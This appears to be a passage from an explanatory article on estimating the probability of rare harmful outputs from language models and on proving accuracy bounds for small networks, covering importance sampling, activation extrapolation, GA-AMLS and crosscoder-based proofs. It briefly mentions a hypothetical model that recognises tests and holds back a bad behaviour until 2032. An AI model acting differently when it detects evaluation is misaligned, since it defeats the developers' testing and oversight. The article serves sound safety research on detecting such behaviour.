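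The difficulty is knowing which tokens to make more common. Wu and Hilton used gradients to estimate how much the target's logit would rise if a given input token changed. Their first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, raises the probability of helpful tokens at each position separately. It runs the model on 256 texts, updates the probabilities and repeats this 256 times. Because it treats each position separately, it can miss combinations, such as an output that requires the last two tokens to be the same.

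Their second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, takes a random walk through the possible texts. At each step it proposes replacing one token, using the gradient to favour replacements likely to raise the target logit. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit texts with a high target logit more often. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from a program that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training.

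Both methods need to find at least one text that triggers the target. If they find none, their estimate is 0.

### Recombining what the model computes inside

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random texts, records the activations (the numbers the model computes internally) and uses them to estimate how often more extreme activations would occur. It doesn't require finding a text that triggers the rare output.

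The better of the two versions, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses the activations just before the final matrix turns them into logits. It splits each list of activations into a part a, which lies along one chosen direction, and a part b, which contains everything else. It assumes that the two parts are independent and combines every a with every b, so 65,536 real runs give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Sorting the a's lets the program count the successful combinations without checking each one.

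For example, suppose the target token comes first only if a + b is above 10, and four runs give these values:

| Run | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

None of the runs produces the target. But the 6 from the first run and the 6 from the second add up to 12, so one of the sixteen combinations succeeds and the estimate is 1/16.

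The example also shows how the method can go wrong. Here a and b are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is extreme, the other is exactly average. If the model only ever produced these four cases, the true probability would be 0. QLD chooses its two parts to be uncorrelated, which doesn't guarantee that they are independent.

The method also works best when both parts contribute equally to the output. In an idealised Gaussian case with a probability of one in a billion, equal contributions require about 32,000 runs. If b counts twice as much as a, the number rises to about 100,000. If only one part matters, the method is no better than ordinary sampling.

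Gaussian Logit Difference, the simpler version of activation extrapolation, fits a Gaussian to the gap between the highest logit and the target's logit, then uses the fit to estimate how often the gap would close.

### The scores

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0. One that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7, so the loss punishes false reassurance more heavily. The average losses over the eight recipes were:

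| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess is used as the baseline because ordinary sampling would nearly always return 0. Every method beat the constant guess on average, though the Gaussian method only barely did. Both kinds of importance sampling beat QLD at every model size, and the random walk did best on the largest model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in that model.

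Even the best-scoring methods make large errors. On the four-layer model, the random walk scored 1.48, about what a method would score if all its estimates were 11 times too high. The constant guess scored about the same as a method whose estimates were all 36 times too high.

The scores behind these averages differ widely between recipes. On the four-layer model, the random walk scored 0.55 on texts that spell out a phrase letter by letter ("A for American R for Return…") and 2.19 on Spanish text, where QLD scored 1.77. But QLD was the best method in only one of the 24 combinations of model and recipe, Spanish text on the one-layer model.

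Importance sampling used at least 256 times as many runs per recipe as QLD, because it needs a new search for each target token, whereas QLD uses the same 65,536 runs for all 256 tokens. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD a much larger sample, it improved for a while and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. They attribute the levelling off to the presumption of independence, because the error from an uneven split would have shrunk as the sample grew.

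### What the result means for the claim

The winning methods used gradients, calculated from the weights, to choose inputs, and then ran the model on each input to see its output. Hilton calls them black-box methods because they don't depend on understanding how the model works, though he admits that the label is somewhat arbitrary when the methods use gradients.

QLD uses only the model's last set of activations and makes the same assumption about every model, so it isn't much of an explanation either. The experiment therefore shows only that a generic assumption about a model's internals did worse than a well-guided search. Nobody had a real explanation of these models, so an estimate based on one couldn't be tested.

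A search can also fail where an estimate from the structure would succeed. Wu and Hilton mention a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input that gives one particular hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return 0. An analyst who knows that the model computes this hash can treat the output as random and estimate the probability of that particular hash as 2^−256. The model waiting for 2032 could be a similar case, if it recognises tests well enough.

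The two approaches also differ in how a developer can use the estimate to train a model. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate means finding inputs that trigger the bad output and training on them, which is adversarial training, a method developers already use. Activation extrapolation produces an estimate without any triggering input, so training a model to lower that estimate would be a new method.

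The events in this experiment are much simpler than the ones that worry developers. They could filter out a single harmful token, but real harm would probably involve long outputs or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second model could define such an event. For example, a program might count as buggy if GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether it contains bugs. The analyst would then have to estimate the behaviour of both models together.

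### Scoring without the true probabilities

The 2024 scores relied on a correction that wouldn't be available in practice. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of 0, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula whose constants they chose to minimise the loss. Choosing the constants this way requires the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

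In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and recipes but a loss that stays finite when an estimate is 0. Without the correction, importance sampling often gave estimates of 0 for the rarest tokens, and QLD tended to overestimate.

They also introduced gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS), a method that works on activations and doesn't need to find a text that triggers the target token. It fits a probability distribution to the activations and draws a population from it. It then keeps the members that come closest to producing the token, copies them, moves the copies at random and repeats with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the population passes each threshold, nine rounds reach a probability of one in a billion.

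With a loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With a loss that penalizes underestimates heavily, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because QLD's errors were mostly overestimates. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on which kind of error is worse.

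GA-AMLS still relies on an unproved assumption. By default, the fitted distribution treats the coordinates of the activations as independent. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, especially on hexadecimal text, to a poor fit in its tails. Their result weakens the claim that searching for inputs is always better, but GA-AMLS doesn't explain the models any more than QLD does.

Estimates from the weights have had a clearer success on a much smaller trained network, a recurrent network that Wu (2025) studied on a toy task in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no prediction, so accuracy on a sample has no useful gradient for training. Networks are normally trained with cross-entropy instead, a loss that depends on how much probability the model gives the right answer. Wu calculated a smooth estimate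 of accuracy from the weights and trained the network to raise it, which often led to higher accuracy than cross-entropy did.

### Finding an explanation and checking it

Unlike all these estimates, a compact proof needs an explanation of the model, but the proof's length doesn't include the work of finding that explanation.

Finding an explanation can take much more work than checking it. Anyone can check that 8,051 is not prime by multiplying 83 by 97. Someone who doesn't know those factors and tries the primes in order has to test 23 of them to find one that divides 8,051. For a product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, checking the factors is still easy, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

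The papers on the small networks in earlier sections report the number of operations in each proof but not the hours of research behind it, so we can't calculate the total effort. That total also depends on how often the research has to be repeated. One proof design worked for all 755 networks that pick the largest number, whereas each group-multiplication network needed its own search.

ARC's AlgZoo collection gives some idea of how hard it is to explain a network fully. It contains tiny recurrent networks and transformers that ARC trained on algorithmic tasks and offers as test cases. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC thinks networks with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become easy to understand before people can fully understand models with billions.

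A useful bound requires much less than full understanding. The transformer that picks the largest of four numbers has 260 times as many weights as the AlgZoo network that ARC understands, yet the cubic proof gives a good bound for it by treating nearly everything as an error term. That works for one layer of attention, but in deeper networks the error terms can easily exceed the effect to be proved.

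ARC plans to build the explanation automatically during training, which would avoid the human effort and could also capture information that the finished weights don't reveal. Suppose a training program tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output happens to be unusually high. A second program that ran alongside it could record that the weights were selected for their high average. Someone who received only the final weights might find no reason for the high average, because there is none beyond the selection. ARC acknowledges that the second program couldn't prove this concisely, so the estimator would have to rely on the record without proof. A compact proof includes a check of the explanation, but it can't use a fact that can't be checked without too much computation.

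### Proofs from crosscoders

Gross has a plan that would automate most of the search and still produce a proof. It uses a crosscoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. The crosscoder joins the activations from all the larger network's layers into one long list and learns to rebuild that list as a sum of features. There may be many thousands of features, but only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

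In the interview with Filan, Gross described the proof roughly as follows:

1. Run the whole dataset through the model and record which features are active at each token, and how strongly.
2. Rebuild the last layer's activations from these features and apply the final matrix. This gives the accuracy the model would have if the crosscoder were perfect, without running the layers in between.
3. Rebuild the first layer's activations from the same features and measure how far they are from the real ones.
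4. Bound how much this difference can grow as it passes through the model, and reduce the accuracy from the second step accordingly.

The first step takes a great deal of computation, but Gross counts it as part of finding the proof. Whoever checks the proof receives the list of features with it.

If the checker must carry out the fourth step separately for every text, the proof saves no computation compared with running the model on every text. The plan therefore assumes that features interact only linearly, meaning that their combined effect is the sum of their separate effects. The program could then bound the error for each feature once and combine these bounds for any text.

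Non-linear steps can break this assumption. Suppose one feature adds 2 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 3. If the features occur separately, ReLU outputs 2 and 0, which sum to 2. If they occur together, the input is −1 and ReLU outputs 0. The problem disappears if each neuron responds to only one of the features active at the same time.

To replace the assumption with a proof, the program has to bound how much the features interact. Gross proposes checking them in pairs, which takes about as much compute as running the model once per pair. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs, so the method would save compute only on a dataset with more than about 50 million entries.

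Checking each feature separately would take much less computation but would probably be useless. If 100 features are active, the program would have to treat each one as though it were the strongest and the other 99 as errors of a similar size. Checking pairs allows the program to identify the strongest feature at each neuron and measure the others against it. Where three or four features interact strongly, it could check larger groups, but the proof would be longer.

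*Measuring nonlinear feature interactions in sparse crosscoders* proposes starting with the strongest and most frequent interactions. If there were no interactions, the work needed for a tight bound would grow only in proportion to the size of the problem.

A crosscoder can have more parameters than the layers it describes and still shorten the proof. Gross explained that the aim is to compress the work of running the model on every input, not the model itself. If few features are active on each text, there is little to calculate, however many features the crosscoder has.

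Unlike the earlier proofs, the plan covers only a dataset that someone has already run through the model, not every possible text. An unusual prompt outside the dataset could combine the same features in a way that the proof doesn't cover. Gross said that encoding only a sample of the dataset would reduce the computation the method needs, but the guarantee would then be probabilistic.

When researchers tried this approach on the story-writing model from the first section, the bound for the whole model was vacuous.

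### The largest networks with a useful bound

The largest trained networks with a published non-vacuous accuracy bound of this kind appear to be those that multiply reorderings of five objects. There are 120 such reorderings, and each network has 128 neurons and 46,200 weights, including the biases. For some of these networks the bound was close to 100%, but checking every input takes only about two seconds.

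The most impressive bound, given the size of the input space, is for a smaller network, a transformer that picks the largest of ten numbers, each with 128 possible values. It has about 12,600 weights if it is as wide as the four-number version. The proof guarantees an average accuracy of at least 88.2% over about 10^21 sequences, far too many to test individually.

Standard verification tools handle networks with many millions of weights, but mostly for narrower claims, such as how a network behaves on inputs close to one image. For language models that write text, researchers so far have only estimates and vacuous bounds. Even the one-layer model in Wu and Hilton's experiment has about 25 million weights in its final matrix, more than 500 times as many as an entire group-multiplication network.
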